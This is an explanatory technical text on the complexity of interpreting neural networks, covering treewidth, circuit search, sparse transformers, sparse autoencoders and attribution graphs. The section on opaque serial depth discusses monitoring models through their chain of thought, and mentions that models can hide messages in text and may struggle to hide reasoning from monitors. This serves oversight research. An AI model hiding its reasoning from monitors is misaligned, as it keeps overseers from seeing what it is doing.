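One can also use the same counts to find the explanations from the previous section. To find a smallest contrastive explanation, one records the fewest features that must change to reach each combination of counts. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, one tracks the combinations reachable when each free feature can take either value, and checks that every final combination gives the same output. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder, because one has to decide which features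 to fix while tracking the set of combinations that the free features could still reach. With width 3 and R = 2 there are 27 combinations, and so 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible sets. With width 4 there are 81 combinations and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets. This method is fixed-parameter tractable in width and threshold, but in the worst case it becomes impractical at a width of around four units.

### Treewidth and rank-width

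Width is the number of units in a layer, regardless of how they are connected. A network with wide layers might still be easy to analyse if its connections were structured simply enough. Treewidth and rank-width are two standard measures of how simple that structure is.

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To find it, we cover the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arrange the groups in a tree. Both ends of every link must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given node must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A tree has treewidth 1 because each group can consist of a parent and one child. Low treewidth makes many problems easy because an algorithm can work through the groups one by one, storing only the possible states of a single group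 at a time.

Rank-width, from the previous section, depends on how many different patterns the links across each split of the graph follow. Ordyniak and colleagues use the fact that a graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3 · 2ᵗ⁻¹, so low treewidth implies low rank-width. Low rank-width does not imply low treewidth, because a graph can have very many links that all follow the same pattern.

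Their theorem concerns circuits built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus majority gates, which here output 1 when at least a specified number of their inputs are 1. For circuits with a constant number of majority gates, finding a smallest explanation is fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's rank-width. This holds for sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, both local and global. The bank's rule, "a, or both b and c", is a circuit with one "or" gate and one "and" gate. Its graph is a tree, so its rank-width is low and the theorem covers it.

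The proof shows why majority gates are a problem. For each kind of explanation, Ordyniak and colleagues write a logical formula that is true of a set of features exactly when the set is such an explanation. They then apply a general algorithm that finds the smallest set satisfying a formula, in time that depends on the formula's length and the rank-width. One clause of fixed length can describe all the "and" gates in a circuit, and the same is true of "or" and "not" gates. Majority gates involve counting, and each needs its own clause, so the formula gets longer with every majority gate. The running time can grow extremely fast as the formula gets longer.

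This is fine for a vote among decision trees, which needs only one majority gate at the end. But every unit of a binarized network is a majority gate, with "not" gates in front of the inputs that have negative weights. A network with thousands of units needs a formula with thousands of clauses, so the theorem isn't useful for it. Units with real-valued weights are even further from the gates the theorem allows.

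Replacing each unit with a small circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that does the counting removes the majority gates, but it makes the treewidth grow with the width of the layer. A count up to R takes about log₂ R binary digits, and W units reading the same features need W such counts side by side, so this construction has a treewidth of around W · log₂ R. An algorithm that tries all the states of a group then takes around 2^(W · log₂ R) = Rᵂ steps, the same growth as in the theorem on binarized networks.

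A dense layer's connections alone give it high treewidth. Suppose two layers have W units each, and every unit in one is linked to every unit in the other. The treewidth is at most W, because each group can contain the whole first layer and one unit of the second. It is also at least W. If we pair W − 1 units of the first layer with W − 1 units of the second and merge each pair into a single node, the treewidth cannot increase, because merging linked nodes never increases it. The merged nodes and the two remaining units are then all linked to each other, so some group must contain all W + 1 of them. If the layers have different widths, the treewidth equals the smaller width. A layer of 20 units that reads 10,000 features therefore has treewidth 20, which is consistent with not counting the inputs in the width.

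Rank-width also grows in proportion to the width of the layers if a binarized network's weights have random signs. In the network's circuit, each unit connects either to a feature or to its negation, depending on the sign of the weight, so with random signs the links no longer follow a few patterns. Without the weights, two fully linked layers have a rank-width of only 1, because all the links follow the same pattern. If all the weights were equal, each unit would depend only on how many features are true, and the layer would be easy to explain.

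Removing most of the connections does not guarantee a small treewidth, because mathematicians have long known that sparse random graphs can have treewidth proportional to their number of nodes. Suppose a random graph has n nodes with ten links each on average. If its treewidth were below n/10, removing at most n/10 nodes could split the rest into two parts, each with at least 0.3n nodes, with no links between them. There are at most 3ⁿ ways to choose the removed nodes and the two parts. For each choice, at least 0.18n² pairs of nodes span the two parts, and the chance that none of these pairs is linked is at most e^(−1.8n). The probability that any such split exists is therefore at most 3ⁿ × e^(−1.8n), or about e^(−0.7n), which is negligible for large n. So a random graph of this kind with a million nodes almost certainly has a treewidth of at least 100,000, even though it contains only about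 five million of the 500 billion possible links.

A trained sparse network is not a random graph, and training might produce modules with few links between them. That would lower the treewidth, but one would have to measure the treewidth directly, because the number of connections doesn't determine it.

### How much can happen between readable steps?

Depth matters in a different way for models that reason in text. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary words, before answering. In a standard transformer, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. A computation with more successive steps than fit into one pass through the layers therefore has to leave some trace in the text. If few steps fit into one pass, overseers may be able to learn a lot from the chain of thought without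 explaining the network itself.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the whole process of writing an answer as one large circuit and mark some of its nodes, such as the tokens, as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable nodes, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the results. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9, with 2 steps for the first hidden layer, 4 for the second and 3 for the output.

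Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable, but the depth of any equivalent circuit is an upper bound on the minimum. For the Gemma 3 family of open models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand that range from 4,490 steps for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model, each at its maximum context length. They also released a program that computes bounds in seconds, though these are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones. Longer contexts hardly affect the bounds. Doubling the number of tokens adds 20 steps for the 27B model.

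Changing the architecture can have a much bigger effect. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens, and T_cot the number of chain-of-thought steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) · log D |
| Transformer that feeds hidden states back in place of reasoning tokens | L · T_cot · (log T + log D) |
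| Model with a lasting memory made of unreadable vectors | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

If a model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did 10,000 steps of reasoning in hidden states, its longest unreadable path would run through 610,000 layers instead of 61. Whether a path counts as unreadable is partly a matter of judgement. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 steps. If the intermediate drafts are interpretable, the bound on the longest unreadable path is 23,571 steps, about 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. Otherwise, the depth is around 48 times as large in the worst case, and about a third of that in normal use, when the model stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

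In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research (2026) propose a stricter rule for such cases. They count a node as readable only if pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, and developers have not added outputs without such a meaning or modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. This rules out continuous "thoughts", invented vocabularies and mixtures of several tokens. A practical advantage is that one can apply the rule before training starts, given the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment.

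By this measure, Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They expect this to continue if developers keep scaling up standard transformers, but designs that reason in hidden states could increase depth greatly. Much less evidence is available for closed models. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who was responding to concerns about the architecture of the company's Astra model, as saying that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. This is a developer's claim about its own models, and it does not specify which nodes OpenAI counts as readable.

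A bound on opaque serial depth would imply that a model must pass something through the readable text to complete any task that needs more successive steps than the bound allows. Theorists believe some tasks are like this, including certain forms of planning, because shallow circuits of reasonable size probably can't solve them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite stress tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to perform well struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

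But the current bounds still allow more than 11,000 successive operations, with billions more in parallel. That could be enough for a good deal of planning, and nobody knows how many steps a given harmful plan would need. A low bound also doesn't make the hidden computation tractable to explain, since sufficient reasons can be hard to find even with a single hidden layer. And people may not understand the information that does pass through the text. Transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and even a truthful sentence in the chain of thought captures only part of the model's state at that point.

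Training can make a chain of thought less informative without changing the model's opaque depth. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a chain of thought counts as readable after reinforcement learning, even if that training has made it illegible. They accept this because they want a number that developers can determine in advance, and they recommend reporting this number alongside direct tests of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. They also suggest that developers disclose when they train a model on the outputs of another model that has high opaque depth, because the new model might pick up skills it could not have learned under monitoring, such as hiding information in its chain of thought.

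## Can circuits be kept small, and can small circuits be found?

A network with thousands of units in each layer may use only a few of them for a given task. The size of that circuit could then serve as a structural parameter even if the network is wide and deep. This requires that a small circuit exists and that someone can find it. Theorists have mostly studied the search, and found that small size alone does not make a circuit tractable to find. Experimenters have worked on existence, and have trained models with far smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but the training was very expensive.

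### Questions about circuits

Adolfi and colleagues analyse several questions that researchers ask about the inside of a network. The bank's network illustrates them. For the applicant with all three advantages, the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ all equal 1, and the network approves her because their sum is at least 1. In the table, removing a unit means setting it to zero, and only hidden units count. The last two columns show how hard each question is for multilayer perceptrons in general.

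| Question | Answer for this applicant | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: can at most k units produce the output on their own? | Yes, any one unit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: does removing some set of at most k units change the output? | Only if k = 3 | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can copying at most k units' values from her run into a refused applicant's run turn the refusal into an approval? | Yes, copying h₂ is enough | NP-complete | NP-hard |
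| Necessary circuit: is there a set of at most k units that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | Only if k = 3 | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k units, or fewer, from a named set? | Yes for k = 2, no for k = 3 | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits are there? | Seven | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Concept units: which units are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another? | h₂ separates house owners from everyone else | polynomial time | open |

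In the all-inputs versions, the same units have to work for every possible input. An ablation, for example, has to change the output every time. The difference between the two columns affects how useful programs called SAT solvers are in practice. These programs determine whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, often quickly. Any NP-complete question can be translated efficiently into such a formula, but theorists believe that no efficient translation exists for sufficient circuits over all inputs.

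Concept units are easy to find because one can check each unit separately. The other questions concern combinations of units, and the effect of a combination doesn't follow from the effects of its members. Removing any one or two of the bank's three hidden units leaves this applicant approved, but removing all three leads to a refusal.

Combinations also cause trouble for the procedure that finds subset-minimal sufficient reasons by dropping features one at a time. Fixing an extra input feature never makes a sufficient reason insufficient. Adding a unit back to a sufficient circuit can change its output, because units can work against each other. Two units that cancel each other out may be removable only as a pair, so the procedure can get stuck at a circuit that contains a smaller one. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a truly minimal circuit, with no limit on its size,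 as an open problem. (They do give a fast algorithm for quasi-minimal circuits, in which at least one unit is known to be indispensable.)

Approximation doesn't help much either. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the size of the smallest sufficient circuit. For the smallest ablation, under a similar assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee a set even within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum size.

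### Why a small circuit can be hard to find

The proof for sufficient circuits uses the puzzle of finding k people in a crowd who all know one another. The network has one input unit, a layer with a unit for each person, a layer with a unit for each pair of acquaintances, and an output unit. When the input is 1, every person's unit equals 1. The unit for a pair works like h₁ in the bank's network, so it equals 1 only if the units of both people do. The output is 1 if the number of pair units equal to 1 is at least k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs among k people.

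Take k = 4, and suppose the crowd has at least six pairs of acquaintances, so that the full network outputs 1. A circuit that also outputs 1 needs the input unit, the output unit and at least six pair units, so a limit of 12 units leaves room for at most four person units. Each pair unit works only if the circuit includes the units for both people in the pair, and four people form six pairs of acquaintances only if they all know one another. So the network has a circuit of at most 12 units that outputs 1 exactly when the crowd contains four people who all know one another. The same construction covers the all-inputs version, because the network's only other input is 0, on which no unit is active.

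This network has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 or 1, and its largest bias and the size and width of the circuit depend only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even with all of these as parameters together. Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for the ablation, patching, necessity and robustness questions, with at least the depth, the number of outputs, the largest weight and the size of the requested set as parameters.

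### Is the model's width the missing parameter?

In the crowd network, only the width has to be large, because every person requires a unit. This is why the list of parameters that don't help includes the width of the circuit but not the width of the model. In their appendix, Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is fixed-parameter tractable if the model's width and depth are both parameters. A network with few layers and few units in each has few units in total, so one can try every subset. This soon becomes impractical, since even 61 layers of 20 units have 2¹²²⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁶⁷. Their theorems on sufficient circuits don't settle the case where the width is small but the depth is large.

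How hard it is to find small circuits depends on precision, as it did for SHAP values. Suppose first that every unit outputs 0 or 1. For a given input, we can go through the layers in order and record the fewest units a circuit needs to produce each pattern of outputs in the current layer. A layer of W units has 2ᵂ patterns, and for each of them we consider 2ᵂ choices of which units to keep in the next layer. This takes about 4ᵂ steps per layer, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in width alone, and practical up to a width of perhaps 15 or 20.

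With unlimited precision, the same problem is NP-hard at a width of four. This follows from the problem of choosing exactly k numbers from a list so that they add up to a target T, which is NP-hard when the numbers have many digits. We build a network with one layer for each number a on the list. In each layer, one unit carries a constant and two carry running totals, with starting values large enough that a circuit must keep all three. The fourth unit is optional, and keeping it adds a to the first total and C − a to the second, where C is at least as large as every number on the list. Two output units check that the circuit has added at least T to the first total and at least kC − T to the second. A circuit with room for k optional units passes both checks only if it keeps k of them and their numbers add up to exactly T.

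So a narrow model would help only if its units also had few possible values. Current models have neither property.

### Testing a small set of units

Robustness has a more useful parameter, which is the size of a set H of units that a researcher names in advance. The question is whether the output survives the removal of any k units in H. For a given input, the researcher can remove each subset of H in turn and run the network. This takes at most 2^|H| runs, however large the rest of the model is, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H. A set of 20 units requires about a million runs, which take 17 minutes at a thousand runs a second. At the same rate, a set of 40 takes 35 years. The problem is hard because of the need to choose among all the units in the model, and naming H in advance removes that need.

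This works only for inputs that we actually run. Adolfi and colleagues say in their main text that the result also covers the all-inputs version, but in their table of results the number of input units must also be small. That requirement is necessary. The network from the section on short explanations represents a logical formula and outputs 1 when at least one hidden unit equals 1. If we add a hidden unit that always equals 1, the output is always 1. Removing this unit then leaves the output unchanged on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding that is coNP-hard. The all-inputs version is therefore hard even when H contains a single unit.

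### Training a model to have small circuits

The theorems don't establish whether the networks people train contain small circuits, and ordinary transformers have not looked promising. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that one earlier method, which built circuits out of learned features, needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. Gao and colleagues changed the training so that smaller circuits would form.

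The researchers trained small transformers on Python code, most with 8 layers and a width of 2,048. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of non-zero weights started at 100% and fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Each model has one dense part, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

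To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One is whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is whether to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", which depends on whether an earlier line defined it as a set or a string. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers passed between layers. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

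For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs it. The search gives every node an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to adjust all the switches together, penalising both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switched-off node is fixed at its average value over the training data. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token.

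The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal performance on the training data. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary in practice, since removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

The factor of 16 compares the circuits that one search method found in two kinds of model. The method is a heuristic, and Gao and colleagues often had to remove leftover nodes by hand, so each measured size is only an upper bound on the smallest circuit. The dense model might contain much smaller circuits that the search missed, and the hardness results suggest that ruling this out would be difficult. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone who needs an explanation, because they can use only the circuits that can be found.

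### A circuit with 12 nodes

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It runs in two steps.

1. In the first layer, two neurons process the token that opens the string. One produces a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other produces a "quote type" value, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head carries the quote type to the end of the string. In attention, each position has a query, a key and a value. A position takes a weighted average of the values at earlier positions, with more weight where its query times the earlier key is larger. Here the key is the quote detector, the value is the quote type, and the query at the last position is a positive constant. The head therefore attends mostly to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the probability of the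 matching closing mark.

Suppose, for example, that the query times the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these products, so the opening mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the weight. If the quote type is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark, and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

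Gao and colleagues worked out two more circuits in this way. They had chosen all three for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. One of the two decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is high enough. They predicted that this method would fail on long lists, which dilute the average, and when an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. Both kinds of input caused errors in the full sparse model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the inputs were unlike those used to find the circuit.

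The parts of a circuit also have connections that the circuit doesn't use. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges. Some nodes respond to other things on ordinary code, so an explanation that holds for the task may not describe what those nodes do elsewhere.

### Sparse connections and the search for circuits

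Weight sparsity can also make small circuits easier to find. In a plain network with one output unit, a hidden unit affects the output only through a chain of connections, so we can build a smallest circuit backwards from the output unit, each time adding a unit that feeds one already in the circuit. If no unit has more than d incoming connections, this produces at most (e·d)ᵏ circuits of k units, where e is about 2.7. We can run each one on a given input. The search is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k and d together, whatever the network's width and depth.

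This doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because the output unit of the crowd network reads from every pair of acquaintances. In a dense network, d is as large as the width, so the method gives no advantage. The method doesn't require low treewidth, which even sparse networks may lack.

The bound is still large, at about 10¹⁷ circuits when d = 10 and k = 12, compared with 2 × 10³⁹ ways of choosing 12 units out of 10,000. A single unit with many connections makes the bound much larger, because d is the maximum, not the average. But 10¹⁷ is a worst-case figure for blind search, and it would stay the same if the network grew a thousandfold with the same d and k.

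### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues expect this gap to narrow somewhat, for example by making better use of neurons that currently do nothing. But they think models with zeros scattered throughout their weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and therefore unlikely to reach the frontier.

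Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. For comparison, one in a thousand of Kimi K3's weights would be 2.8 billion. Below the tens-of-millions limit, widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its performance and its circuits, because the same number of connections was spread over more units. They suggest building sparse models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the hope that dense models use similar circuits. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

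Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse circuits to the dense models people use. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a "bridge" between the two before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

The training rewards good predictions by the sparse model and accurate predictions of the other model's activations by the encoders and decoders. It also rewards matching the dense model's final predictions when a run starts in one model and crosses over to the other, in either direction. Ideally the two models would be interchangeable at every layer in any combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each layer, so the training covers only runs with a single crossing.

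In one test, Gao and colleagues gave a 4-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would have to change to represent a single mark instead, and applied the corresponding change to the dense model through a bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

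These tests show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model performs the task with a similar circuit, since many different computations could use the same information. The tests involve two features in a very small model, and Gao and colleagues present them as preliminary. For frontier models, they propose bridging only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception, because covering all of the training data would take too much compute.

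### Can single weights be explained?

Another way to avoid depending on particular tasks is to ask what each weight does across all the training data. In a sparse model, the zero weights do nothing, so only the others need explaining. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this approach with an automated procedure. It removes one weight, records where in a text the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

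A good rule should apply wherever the weight matters and nowhere else. To test this, the weight is removed everywhere, then restored in two separate runs, once only where the rule applies and once only where it doesn't. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by Δ, and restoring it in some places leaves the loss r above its original level, the share of the increase recovered is 1 − r/Δ. A rule passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75% of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover everything.

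The procedure covered four models: the sparse code model by Gao and colleagues, one sparse and one dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that have a passing rule. The strict test repeats the measurement on ten new samples of text and counts only weights that pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strict test |
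|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture, and sparsity raises the strict rate about sixfold between them. Results from the dense models also show that testing a rule on the text used to write it can be misleading. When tested this way, 12% of Pythia-70m's weights appear to have explanations, but nearly all of those explanations fail the strict test.

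Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no rule that passes reliably. The true share of explainable weights could be higher, because the rules mostly check one token or its neighbours and can't easily express something like "inside an open string". In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal does the most damage have a rule that passes. The pass rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

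### Making an existing model sparse

Researchers may not need to train a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB of two mostly zero matrices. This creates a new layer of units between the input and output of W. Each unit reads from the few inputs with non-zero entries in A and writes to the few outputs with non-zero entries in B, so researchers can keep it, remove it or count its connections like any other unit of a circuit.

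The aim is to choose A and B, with a limited number of non-zero entries, so that hAB is as close as possible to hW for the activations h that the model produces. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use a heuristic that improves A and B in turn.

In their largest replacement, they did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, leaving 26.77 million non-zero weights. Errors built up across layers, giving the model a loss of 3.90. Further training of only the non-zero weights reduced the loss to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch at the same sparsity reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, and the training from scratch used 2.884 billion, about 140 times as many.

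The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely reduced performance or even improved it. Removing the decomposed model's circuits noticeably reduced performance on all four. The low connection counts come from the zeros, not just from splitting the matrix. When Yan and colleagues split a matrix into two dense ones that reproduced it exactly, the circuits needed more connections.

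Converting a dense model to a sparse one this way takes much less compute, but the result is far less sparse. About 68% of the weights in the decomposed GPT-2 are zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models by Gao and colleagues, so its units have many more connections to trace. Because of the additional training, the decomposed model is also no longer just a rewritten form of the original, so a circuit found in it must be checked against the original before it can count as an explanation.

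Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and again found circuits with fewer connections than other methods did. But they replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model dense, so the circuits describe one step of the computation and not how the model carries out a whole task.

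## Can the number of active features be kept small?

Sparse training makes circuits smaller by changing the model. Most researchers instead leave the model as it is and look for a description of its activations in which only a few learned features are active on each token. The number of active features is a plausible structural parameter because it is usually between ten and a few hundred, even for large models. But whoever trains the description largely chooses this number, and lowering it makes the description less accurate. Even a hundred features, though few enough for a person to read through, are many for an algorithm that has to try combinations of them.

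### More features than dimensions

Many individual units in a language model are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the model must represent three properties. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a property, we multiply the activations by its direction, entry by entry, add up the results and treat negative totals as zero. If only the first property is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so we read all three correctly. If the first two are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and we read only 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are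 present, the directions cancel out and we read zero for each. Overlapping directions therefore work only when few properties are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions from a model's activations. It turns a list x of n activations into a much longer list f of M feature values, and then reconstructs x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

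Here σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the M columns together form the dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the basic training objective as minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and ‖f‖₀ is the number of non-zero features. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a larger error.

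A transcoder has the same structure, but it reads the input of a feed-forward network and predicts that network's output, so its features describe what the layer computes, not just what its activations contain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward networks in that layer and all later ones.

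### Small counts from large dictionaries

The number of active features is separate from the size of the dictionary, and the two have changed very differently. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one of 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic report these figures for their largest cross-layer transcoders.

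| Model | Learned features | Active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, a small 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

On an average token, fewer than one in 100,000 features is active. Enlarging the dictionary didn't increase the number of active features. In 18L the number stayed roughly the same while the error fell, and in Haiku both fell. This is encouraging, because more capable models will probably need larger dictionaries. But Haiku, the larger model, still had more active features than 18L and almost twice the error, even with three times as many features in its dictionary. Two models are too few to show a trend, and the counts depend on how strongly the training penalised active features.

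*Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, shows that the trainer largely decides how many features are active. McDougall and colleagues set a target count between 10 and 150 and penalised the squared distance from it. Their single-layer dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features. Reconstructions were more accurate with more active features and with larger dictionaries.

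One can make the active feature count of almost any model small, so it is more useful to measure how much of the model's behaviour is preserved at a given count. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by replacing all the feed-forward networks in 18L with the transcoder's reconstructions. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute whose predictions differ this often cannot replace the original model without some correction.

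### Is a hundred a small number?

Without a shortcut, finding five active features whose removal changes the model's answer requires searching through sets of five, and finding the smallest set of active features that is enough to produce the answer may require searching through all subsets.

| Active features | Sets of five | All subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 1,024 |
| 88 | 39 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
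| 100 | 75 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 235 | 5.7 billion | 5.5 × 10⁷⁰ |

At a thousand runs a second, trying every set of five features takes 21 hours if there are 100 features and about two months if there are 235. Trying all subsets is infeasible in both cases.

These counts are also for a single token, and most answers depend on several tokens. A prompt of ten tokens with 235 active features each has 2,350 in total, which can form about 600 trillion sets of five. The number of features an exact search has to consider therefore grows with the length of the text, even if the count per token stays constant. For ordinary sparse autoencoders, the count also covers only one layer, so 100 active features in each of 60 layers make 6,000 per token. A cross-layer transcoder's count already includes all layers.

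Explaining a whole task can take many more features than explaining one answer. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit addition problems in 18L, where an average of 88 features are active on each token. Different features are active for different sums, so a full explanation of how the model adds can be long even if the explanation of each answer is short.

### From features to attribution graphs

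Features are more useful when we know how they affect each other. An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's next token. Ameisen and colleagues build one in five steps.

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, which are the attention weights at every position. They also record the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They hold all these values fixed from then on.
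2. They replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder's features. For each layer and position, they add an error node, which contains the difference between the network's true output and the reconstruction.
3. They draw an edge from each active feature, input token and error node to every later feature or output that it directly affects. The strength of the edge is a · w, where a is the activation of the source and w is its total weight on the target through all the fixed connections.
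4. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand, and test the resulting account on the original model by suppressing or boosting groups of features.

The error nodes make the substitute reproduce the original model's output exactly on this prompt. Goodfire, an interpretability company, distinguishes this local replacement model from a full replacement model, which uses the reconstructions without correcting them.

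*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses an intermediate step of this kind, because the test didn't rely on the substitute to produce the answer.

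### Why the graphs are tractable

When the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature becomes active when its input reaches 1. It receives 0.9 from Texas features, 0.6 from "say a capital" features, 0.2 from an error node and −0.3 from another source. We want the smallest set of sources that keeps the feature active no matter which other sources we remove. In the worst case, we remove every positive source outside the set and keep the negative one. The Texas features alone would then give 0.6, which is too little, but adding the "say a capital" features gives 1.2, which is enough.

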